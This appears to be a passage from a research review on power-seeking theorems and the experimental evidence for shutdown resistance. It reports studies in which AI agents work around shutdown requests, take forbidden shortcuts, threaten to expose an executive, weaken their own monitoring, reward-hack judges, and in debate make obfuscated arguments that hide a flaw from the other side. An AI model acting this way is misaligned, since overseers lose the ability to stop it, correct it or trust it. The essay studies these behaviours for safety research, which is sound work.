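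Thorstad (2024) made an earlier version of the argument in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers and describe what might happen if nobody used any judgement in building the agent. He also finds it odd to model an agent clever enough to overpower humanity as a simple reinforcement learner that cannot understand why it should not do so.

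Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers have good intentions, but thought a reward function without bad incentives might be hard to find. The idea of training-compatible goals suggests a better reply. Most people grow up with many chances to help or harm others, and parents and teachers respond to what they do. But an agent's training may never have given it a real opportunity to escape shutdown, so its good behaviour elsewhere may not show what it would do if it had one.

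Thorstad expects broader training to close such gaps. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to give everyone tumours for research. The refusal is evidence that the model understands the moral objection, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a task. Researchers have to test that by watching agents work.

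### If desires really were random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad attacks. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she would probably make. Her desires assign a value to each complete way the world could go. In a one-off choice between any two actions with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

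Sia also has three weaker biases. She tends to preserve her current desires, to make choices that give her more choices later, and to leave less to chance. The last bias arises, for example, when she has three options, one with a certain outcome and two that are each a coin flip between two further outcomes. If the values of all five outcomes come from the same bell curve, the certain option is best about 37 per cent of the time and each gamble about 32 per cent. The best of three options usually has an unusually high value, and a gamble is less likely to have one because averaging two outcomes pulls its value towards the middle. The bias towards preserving desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

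Gallow's result is compatible with that of Turner and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. In the hallway, the agent is as likely to prefer shutdown to any particular end state as the reverse. It still enters the room in 3 cases out of 4, because any of the room's three end states might be better than shutdown. Critics of Gallow have made the same point about means such as improving technology, which might be the first step in most of the best plans even if no plan is more likely than any other to be the best. The bias Gallow describes towards having more choices later partly overlaps with this point.

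The main disagreement is about whether survival and power give an agent more choices outside the toy model. Gallow thinks they may do so in particular decisions but not in general. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity could remove options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

Gallow also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he does not value the money more than the time it would take. Similarly, gathering resources first would slow down an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Some people reply that a superintelligence would have to give up little that it wants to acquire resources, but that already assumes something about its desires.

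Several critics have objected to Gallow's probability distribution over desires. Gallow replies, fairly, that they should say which distribution they would use instead. The obvious answer is the distribution that training produces, but nobody can specify it.

*The Veto Variable* tries to do without a distribution by generalising the argument about the coffee-fetching robot. Any agent whose goal requires it to keep running has a reason to avoid interruption, unless it expects the interruption to correct its goal or its mistakes. The argument does not establish how strong this reason is compared with everything else the agent cares about, and *The Veto Variable* concedes that an agent with an incentive to do something will not necessarily do it.

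### Is reward the agent's goal?

Turner's first theorems were about policies that are optimal for a reward function. They apply most directly to a trained agent if it pursues the reward used to train it, and Turner's 2022 essay on reward gives reasons to doubt that trained agents do this.

His argument is easiest to follow for policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. In these methods the reward only scales each change to the network's weights, so the network need not represent the reward or have it as a goal. As Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote, reward affects how a network generalises but does not ensure that it will pursue reward in situations unlike its training. If the corridor's designers moved the reward of 2, an agent in the habit of going left would keep going left until further training changed the habit.

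Critics reply that this describes only some algorithms. Others learn to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. DreamerV3, which performs well on many tasks, learns a model of its environment and trains on the rewards that the model predicts. A system that planned with such a model could compare 8.1 with 2 and walk right in the corridor. If its designers changed its reward predictions, it would take a different route without any practice. For such a planner, predicted reward works much like a goal. The critics expect the most capable future systems to be closer to planners, because habits learned from past rewards are not enough to do things nobody has done before.

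This seems a good reason to limit Turner's argument to certain kinds of training. It does not fully restore the original theorems, because a planner pursues its own estimate of reward, which may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Language-model agents fall somewhere between the two cases. Policy-gradient training may have shaped their habits, but they can also write out several plans and compare them.

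### Turner's change of mind

In an early online discussion of the theorems, the AI researcher Richard Ngo told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. An optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. Ngo compared optimal policies to a cheat sheet, which can produce the same answers as skill in very simple cases but isn't skill. He added that he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, yet could be confident that AlphaStar, an AI that plays it, would not take over the world.

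Turner replied that optimal agents were a simplified problem worth solving first, before asking which differences from real agents matter. He later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been right. He called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less useful.

He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that have a utility function and plan in terms of their own concepts. Such an agent considers the outcomes it can imagine, scores them, and chooses a plan. A researcher would count outcomes as the agent represents them. If the agent has only one concept for being off, shutdown is a single outcome, even if engineers have built ten dream states that can follow it. The relevant goals are the ones that training might instil, which may differ from the rewards a designer might write down.

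This reading answers the Dreamland objection better, and it does not require the agent to want reward. But it makes the theorems harder to apply, because a researcher has to know whether a network plans, how it divides up the possible outcomes, and which goals its training tends to produce. When somebody tries to switch off the agent that is fixing the billing error, the agent may compare the outcomes of staying on and being switched off. Or it may just carry on with the ticket, and then the theorems do not explain its behaviour, even if it ignores the request to stop.

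## Do language-model agents behave as the theorems predict?

An experiment in which agents avoid shutdown confirms the *conclusion* of the power-seeking theorems, but it confirms the *mechanism* only if the agents avoid shutdown because staying on helps them reach their goals.

An agent can also produce the same behaviour because it loses track of an instruction or copies people. OpenAI reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. Fortune (2026) describes University of California experiments in which models acted to keep other models running, which usually doesn't help with an agent's own task. The models may have been imitating how people in their training data protect one another, and the researchers also suggest a general aversion to harming other agents.

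Researchers can separate some of these causes by changing one feature of a situation and watching whether the behaviour changes.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Staying on helps the agent finish its task | It resists during the task but not afterwards |
| The agent values its own survival | It resists even after the task is over |
| It does not know which instruction has priority | It stops once somebody states the priority |
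| It has lost track of an instruction | It stops if somebody repeats the instruction |
| It takes the shutdown for part of a puzzle | It resists less in ordinary settings |

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen models maths problems to fetch and solve one at a time. Partway through, a message warned each model that fetching the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

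In those runs, nobody had told the models to accept shutdown. Adding an instruction to do so cut resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 per cent when the researchers added that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

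Thorstad does not find the first result surprising, since the models had a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He compares the result with a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which says that, under certain conditions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects while running to what it expects once off. One condition is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with its off switch as such. Thorstad thinks this condition may describe the models well until somebody asks them to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to.

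Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro to find out why it resisted. They used a stricter measure, counting any response other than immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs when given no advance instruction about shutdown, and in 84 per cent when instructed to allow it. When it failed, it mentioned finishing the task or saving its work in its written reasoning. They then told it that shutdown took priority over everything else and that complying meant fetching the next problem. It complied every time, as did o3 and o4-mini. All three still complied when also told that a newer model would replace them.

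Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive did, but they did not claim their wording would work everywhere. Schlatter's team had also tried clearer wordings, which worked less well even in the DeepMind version of the test.

In another version, the shutdown request came after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. Their compliance is evidence against a drive to survive, but the instrumental argument also predicts it, because an agent that has finished its task loses nothing by shutting down. The experiment can't distinguish an agent that resists for the sake of its task from one that is unsure which of two instructions to follow, because both should resist when the instructions conflict and comply when they don't.

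The two explanations may also be less different than they look. A model that works around a shutdown because it would stop the model finishing its task is reasoning instrumentally about a goal it got from its prompt. Some defenders of instrumental convergence say they never expected more than this. In their view, agents with different tasks will each rediscover that staying on is useful, without any lasting wish to survive. Sceptics answer that if a goal comes from a prompt, another sentence in the prompt can limit it. They worry more about goals that persist from one task to the next, and the maths test provides little evidence about those. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is about goals acquired in training, so the test provides little evidence about it either.

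### Changing only whether the shortcut helps

A better test of the mechanism would change how useful a behaviour is without making instructions conflict. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes such a comparison. It has seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credit. The agent can either scale down services and request an extension, or take credit from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts involve interfering with a scheduled shutdown or using somebody else's account.

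They ran all eight variants of every task three times with each of ten models, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per variant.

| Variant | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 |
| As baseline, but somebody is watching | 6 |
| As baseline, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| As baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| As baseline, but success is critical and the stakes are existential | 3 |
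| As baseline, but the official route is blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

Agents took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent of the total. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for 66.3 per cent of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. Three of the seven tasks account for 85 per cent of them. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular agent's behaviour.

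Blocking the official route had the largest effect, a rise of 15.7 percentage points, as one would expect of agents that break rules when they need to. But it also creates the kind of conflict found in the maths test, because the agent has an instruction to finish the task and a rule against the only way of finishing it. Most agents accepted failure, and only 12 per cent of these runs ended with the task complete, whereas an agent that cared only about finishing, and knew how, would have taken the shortcut every time. In the cloud-credit task, GLM-5.1 moved the credit and wrote that finance would reconcile it later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped.

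The last two variants in the table avoid the conflict. The rules permit the shortcut in both, and the variants differ only in whether it helps with the task. An agent that was confused about priorities, or that liked collecting resources for their own sake, should behave much the same in both. An agent that chooses actions for their usefulness should take the shortcut only when it helps. Agents took it 17 times when it was useful and once when it was not. If usefulness made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 7,000 tries. That figure assumes the runs are independent, but the same models and tasks recur, so the true odds are less extreme. The comparison is still the best evidence so far that usefulness affects what these agents do.

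The comparison supports only a modest claim, that agents use a permitted shortcut when it helps and ignore it when it doesn't, as a sensible employee would. It does not show that usefulness leads agents to break rules, because the benchmark has no variant in which the shortcut is both forbidden and useless. In the baseline, where the shortcut is forbidden but useful, agents used it in only 4 of 210 runs, so usefulness can account for at most 4 violations.

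The power-seeking theorems also include a claim about *most* goals, which the benchmark can't test. Its designers chose seven tasks and built a useful shortcut into each, so the results don't show how often power or survival would help in tasks that weren't designed to include one. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues themselves say that the behaviour does not by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis.

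Raising the stakes made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence against the mechanism. An agent has more reason to break a rule when finishing the task matters more, but only if breaking the rule helps it finish. Agents completed the task in about 99 per cent of runs when the official route was open, so a shortcut could barely improve their chance of finishing, however important the task was. A variant that combined high stakes with a blocked route would be more informative.

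Simple ignorance of the rules is a less likely explanation here than in the maths test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had AI models review the transcripts of all 86 cases. In 83 of them, the agent had used a shortcut to advance its task, and the other three look like scoring errors. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document stating the relevant rule or limit. In 78, its own messages connected the shortcut to the task. However, an agent may open a document without understanding it, and its explanation may not describe what caused its action.

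A follow-up tested only the two Gemini models, on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when they were allowed to finish by reporting the obstacle. The mechanism predicts this drop, because the models now had another way to succeed. But a general reminder to report obstacles rather than break the rules also reduced the number to 4 of 18, and so did a specific statement of the rule. There were too few runs to tell whether the models responded to the new way of succeeding or just to clearer instructions.

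### Stopping in the middle of ordinary work

Biyani and colleagues' method, ShutdownMod, turns recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests. It cuts off a recording partway through, adds a request to stop, and gives the result to a model as if that model had done the work so far. The researchers used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents). They tested each of seven models with six wordings of the request at ten points in every recording. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from the authorised operator.

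Models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed to stop in at most 0.3 per cent of tests on all three.

An AI classifier sorted the reasons models gave for not stopping. The table shows the main reasons as percentages of the failures in each collection.

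| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The task is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The model agrees to stop but selects "defer" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

Only the first two reasons clearly fit the theorems' mechanism, and together they cover between a quarter and a third of the failures. In one of these failures, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished work. But nearly a fifth of the failures on SWE-chat look like mistakes in filling in a form, and in half of the failures on SWE-bench the model kept working without giving a reason.

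Doubts about who sent the request explain part of the rest. In separate runs without the signature check, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23 per cent of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with none when it could check. Some caution is desirable, because an agent that obeys any text telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues hid false shutdown requests in the data agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. But doubt can't explain every failure, since 61 per cent of the failures on SWE-chat came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine.

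One of the six wordings told the agent that the team had cancelled its task and would not use its changes. An agent that resists only to finish its task should have little reason to resist this request. This wording produced the fewest failures in all three collections, with 0.3 per cent on SWE-chat compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain request to stop. That fits the explanation that agents resist in order to finish their tasks, but the wordings also differ in other ways. In the runs without a signature check, a request on behalf of a human overseer produced the fewest failures instead.

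The effect of the request's timing is no clearer. An agent near the end of its task is more likely to finish, so it arguably has more to lose by stopping. Failures did rise on SWE-bench, from 0.3 per cent at the start of the recordings to 1.2 per cent at the end, but they peaked in the middle on Terminal-Bench and hardly changed on SWE-chat.

ShutdownMod also tests only what an agent does after a request arrives. An agent that manipulated people into never making the request would count as fully compliant, although according to the theorems it has as much reason to do that as to refuse. As in the other studies, the agents' goals came from their instructions, so the results do not show how an agent would behave if it had acquired a goal in training.

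### How far the evidence goes

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, argues that the experimental record supports instrumental convergence. Chin gives weight to the similar results that Anthropic, Palisade Research (where Schlatter's team works) and Apollo Research reached with different methods. Agreement between experiments is more informative than agreement between formal models, because each experiment observes a real system. But as Chin acknowledges, all three groups deliberately put agents under pressure, for instance by removing harmless ways out. Their results show that many language models can act to protect themselves or their goals under pressure, but not why they do it or how often they would in ordinary use.

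The instrumental argument does not easily explain the result of one of these experiments. Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Many threatened to expose him. Most still did so when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and said that the replacement model would have the same goals. An agent that cares only about its goal has little reason to resist a successor that will pursue that goal at least as well. Some models wrote that they did not trust the description of their successor, which would give them a reason to resist. Others simply asserted that self-preservation mattered. Most of the models therefore behaved as the theorems predict, though many may have done so for a different reason.

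Incidents outside experiments are even harder to interpret. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in October in which agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no "satisfying explanation". The agents could instead have misread an instruction or tried to avoid oversight.

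Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will. He denies that this is good evidence that they would resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, which the argument for existential risk requires. His four reasons concern the maths test. It involved no serious harm, and it was a single task in a single study. Most of the resistance came from one model, Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed the resistance in the DeepMind version.

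A defender can answer the second and third reasons fairly well with the newer studies. Agents took forbidden shortcuts or ignored genuine shutdown requests in many kinds of work, and none of the seven models in ShutdownMod complied every time. But the rates in these studies were low, and close to zero for the most cautious models. The results weaken both the claim that shutdown resistance is a quirk of one test and the claim that capable agents resist by default.

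The fourth reason is the most contested. A defender of the theorems can argue that clear instructions worked because current models give them great weight, and that the models may still have a weaker tendency to protect their tasks. Nobody can list in advance every harmful act that might help an agent complete its task. The newsletter thezvi makes a related point about failures at OpenAI, warning that developers who keep patching individual problems without fixing the underlying one risk a serious failure later. A sceptic can reply that if agents reliably give priority to a plain request from a person, they differ from the agents in the theorems in the respect that matters. Both positions are reasonable, and to decide between them, researchers would have to test whether one general instruction to accept correction still works in situations that its writers did not foresee.

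A defender can respond to the absence of serious harm by pointing out that models got around a shutdown merely to finish some maths problems, so they might do more for a goal that mattered more. Thorstad replies, using the reasoning of the off-switch game, that an agent that cared about people would take an urgent request to stop as evidence of danger and comply. There is little evidence for either prediction. The benchmark by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied how much success mattered, but not how much harm the agent would do by carrying on.

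### When an agent suspects a test

All of these results depend on how the models understood their situation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, making the measured rate of misbehavior too low. Chin notes that in Anthropic's experiment, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the scenario as real in its reasoning.

Suspicion can also raise the measured rate. In the DeepMind study, among the runs in which Gemini had been instructed to allow shutdown but did not comply at once, 89 per cent included reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. Rajamanoharan has compared the model's situation to an escape room, where a voice announcing that the game will end if you take the key might be part of the game. Since the error can go in either direction, researchers can't treat a measured rate as a lower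 or an upper limit on the real one.

Comparing variants helps if the models are equally suspicious of being tested in both. This is fairly plausible for the useful and useless shortcuts, but less so for the blocked route, since a task that is impossible without breaking a rule looks more like a trap. In one run with the blocked route, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test of this kind and took the shortcut anyway. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that models clearly mentioned being tested in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, but they could not count suspicions that the models never wrote down.

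To estimate how much their tests looked like tests, Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. After the shutdown exchange, the average was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use from a separate collection averaged 0.81, so the judges rated the SWE-chat tests no more likely to be evaluations than real conversations. But the SWE-chat recordings averaged 0.43 before the exchange, so the shutdown request itself made ordinary work look much more like a test. The models under test may also notice different clues than the judges did.

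## Can a theorem's assumptions be checked against a trained model?

The shutdown experiments tested what agents do, but often could not show whether they did it for the reason a theorem gives. Researchers can also check a theorem's assumptions. Sometimes they can measure the quantity an assumption describes, and sometimes a trial reveals that an assumption fails in a way that matters. When they can't observe an assumption directly, they can test a prediction that follows from it.

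### How large are a reward model's errors?

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy reward, so it contains errors. To limit the damage, developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the original model. The standard measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

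D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x and P(x) is the probability that the trained model does. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and large when the trained model often gives answers that the original almost never would.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat each score as the sum of the answer's true value and an error. They prove that whether this penalty protects against a faulty proxy depends on how common very large errors are.

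Suppose a score is the sum of true value and error, which are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. The expected true value is then half the score, so it rises as the score rises, from 2 at a score of 4 to 50 at a score of 100.

Now suppose the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, one error in t³ might be larger than t. Errors above 99 are then only about 6 per cent more common than errors above 101, so an answer worth +1 is hardly more likely to score over 100 than an answer worth −1. If true value has a standard deviation of 1, answers that score over 100 have an average true value of about 0.03.

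The penalty does not help, because a model can raise its average score a lot by occasionally giving hugely overrated answers. If 1 per cent of its answers have errors above 1,000, its average score rises by more than 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If one answer in 100,000 has an error above a million, the average score rises by as much and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. The true value of its answers hardly changes in either case. If the errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the same two changes would produce divergences of about 5,000 and 5 million, because the original model would essentially never give such answers.

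Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed case catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They also prove that if true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets true value rise without limit.

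### What the measurements showed

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B, to find out which case applies. They had both models score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and had Starling score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with bell curves and applied the Hill estimator, a standard statistic for how slowly a tail thins out. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

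Random samples rarely include the most extreme cases, so the paper also reports a search for text that Starling overrated. The best text found scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the chat model. A model that used this text in 1 per cent of replies would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13. In the heavy-tailed case, a model could raise its score a lot with very little KL divergence.

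This is about as direct as a check on an assumption gets, but it has gaps. Kwa and colleagues measured the scores but had to infer that the errors were also light-tailed, because calculating the errors requires true values that nobody has. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and both reward models are very small by current standards.

The favourable theorem also requires value and error to be independent. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues found that when a model is optimized too hard against a reward model, the true quality of its answers eventually falls. According to the theorem, this should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, although the OpenAI reward models that Gao's team used might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

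Independence is hard to replace with something weaker. It might seem enough for the errors to average zero at every level of true value. But suppose that only middling answers, those worth between −1 and 1, have errors at all, with a standard deviation of 2. Almost every answer with a very high score is then a middling one with a lucky error. However high the score, the average true value levels off at about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among middling answers the better ones need less luck.)

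More recent evidence also points to dependence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted the answer, so it always lay between 0 and 1 and enormous errors were impossible. As training continued, the reward still rose while the share of correct answers fell, because the model had learned which wrong answers the judge would accept.

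### Better penalties and better measurements

One response to the theorem is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which grows much faster when a model favours answers that the original model almost never gave. In the example with cubic tails, one version of this penalty, log Σ P(x)²/Q(x), would rise from about 11.5 to 18.4 as the overrated answers became rarer and more extreme, while the KL penalty fell towards zero. The paper proves that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the average score for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for tails as heavy as these. Where the proof applies, it rules out one kind of disaster, but the answers may still be bad.

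Developers can also change the reward model, and with it the errors it makes. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give low scores to unfamiliar answers. The KL penalty improved results considerably with an ordinary reward model, but the language model did better without a penalty when the reward model was pessimistic. So the penalty's usefulness depends on the reward model's errors, as the theorem implies.

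Rare, enormous scores can be real. A trading agent's profits are heavy-tailed, and if its developers cap the reward to be safe, it has no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of optimising a measure depends on how the tail of the true goal compares with the tail of the gap between goal and measure. If the goal has the heavier tail, optimising the measure remains useful. As the gap's tail gets heavier, further optimisation first becomes useless and then does harm.

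Measurements have also become more specific. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail separately for each prompt, since a reward model may score arithmetic reliably but give high scores to bad poems. It uses the estimate to decide how cautiously to choose among candidate answers. But the tail of the scores doesn't show whether the high-scoring answers are good. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore checks how an answer's rank by score relates to its true usefulness, which requires answers that somebody has already marked. This check comes closer to measuring the dependence that Kwa and colleagues suspected, but developers most need it for tasks that people cannot mark reliably, where it is hardest to do.

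### Debaters who cannot find the flaw

Debate is a proposal for training AI systems on such tasks. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe a game in which two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and each AI tries to win.

"AI Safety via Debate" proves that debate with optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge only needs to do fairly quick calculations. Suppose one debater, Alice, says how many primes there are below a million. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and the process repeats.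 After about 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

Bob can do this only if he knows the right count for each part. The theorem guarantees that he does, because optimal play allows the debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues presented their theorem as an analogy. They wrote that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and that only experiments could show whether this is true in a particular setting.

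The assumption that debaters can find the flaw in a false argument did not hold in trials with human debaters that Beth Barnes described in 2020. Dishonest debaters could break a false claim into so many difficult pieces that nobody could find the faulty one, even when both sides knew it existed.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this *obfuscated arguments* problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that she is lying about at least one range, but to say which, he would have to find a factor, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer do this quickly. Bob, the honest debater, therefore loses the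 argument even though both debaters know the answer.

Everybody already knew that real debaters have limited computing power, but the trials showed that this limit could let the dishonest debater win. The theorists could in principle have worked that out on paper, just as the auction designers could have foreseen some of the problems they found in the laboratory. A few bad debates were enough to expose the failure, but no number of good ones could have shown that the assumption of unlimited computing power never mattered.

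### A new theorem with a new assumption

In the prover-estimator protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed in response, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and gets a larger reward the further off it was.

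Suppose Alice makes ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides a flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to 0.01. So Alice gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw from both Bob and herself.

They prove that Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has. How much more he may need depends on the number of smaller claims, q, because the bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ. This factor is about a billion when q is 10, so in practice each claim has to split into only a few parts.

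For an honest Alice to win, her argument must be *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. But if only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, an error in any one of those 50 reverses the result, so ρ is 50. A proof with 20 steps, all of which must be correct, has a ρ of 20.

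When an honest debater has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them. This failure is safe, but it would exclude much of mathematics and programming, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole result. Even stable arguments may be hard to train on. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of 5, the theorem guarantees the honest debater an average payoff of only 1/4,096, which could easily be lost in training noise.

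The first version of the theorem was wrong, and no experiment on language models would have revealed the error. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, and the proof did not work until three members of the team replaced them with the overall probability of each claim.

In October 2026, some of the same researchers published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one smaller claim to dispute. Suppose Alice claims that most papers in a field support her, and cites two thirds of them. If most papers do not support her, at least a quarter of those she cites must not, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by picking a cited paper at random. With five levels of argument, the chance is at least 1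 in 1,024, so a few thousand repetitions will very probably expose her. With 99 papers at each level, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion steps.

This protocol covers the same stable problems as the earlier one, but its guarantee applies to every question rather than the average one. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers individual questions.

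Every revision since 2018 has kept the assumption that the black box always gives the right answer, and that assumption is now probably the one most in need of checking. In theoretical work from 2026, Voudouris and colleagues found that a dishonest debater may be able to win if judges make systematic errors.

### Debates between language models

In the maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues, debate kept a fallible judge about as accurate as it had been at the start of training. The model also played a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. It also stayed near its peak, which matters when there is no answer key for deciding when to stop training.

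But this worked only after they limited the length of the critic's replies. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long replies. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation by default. They add that a 150-word limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining its criticisms. In similar work by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

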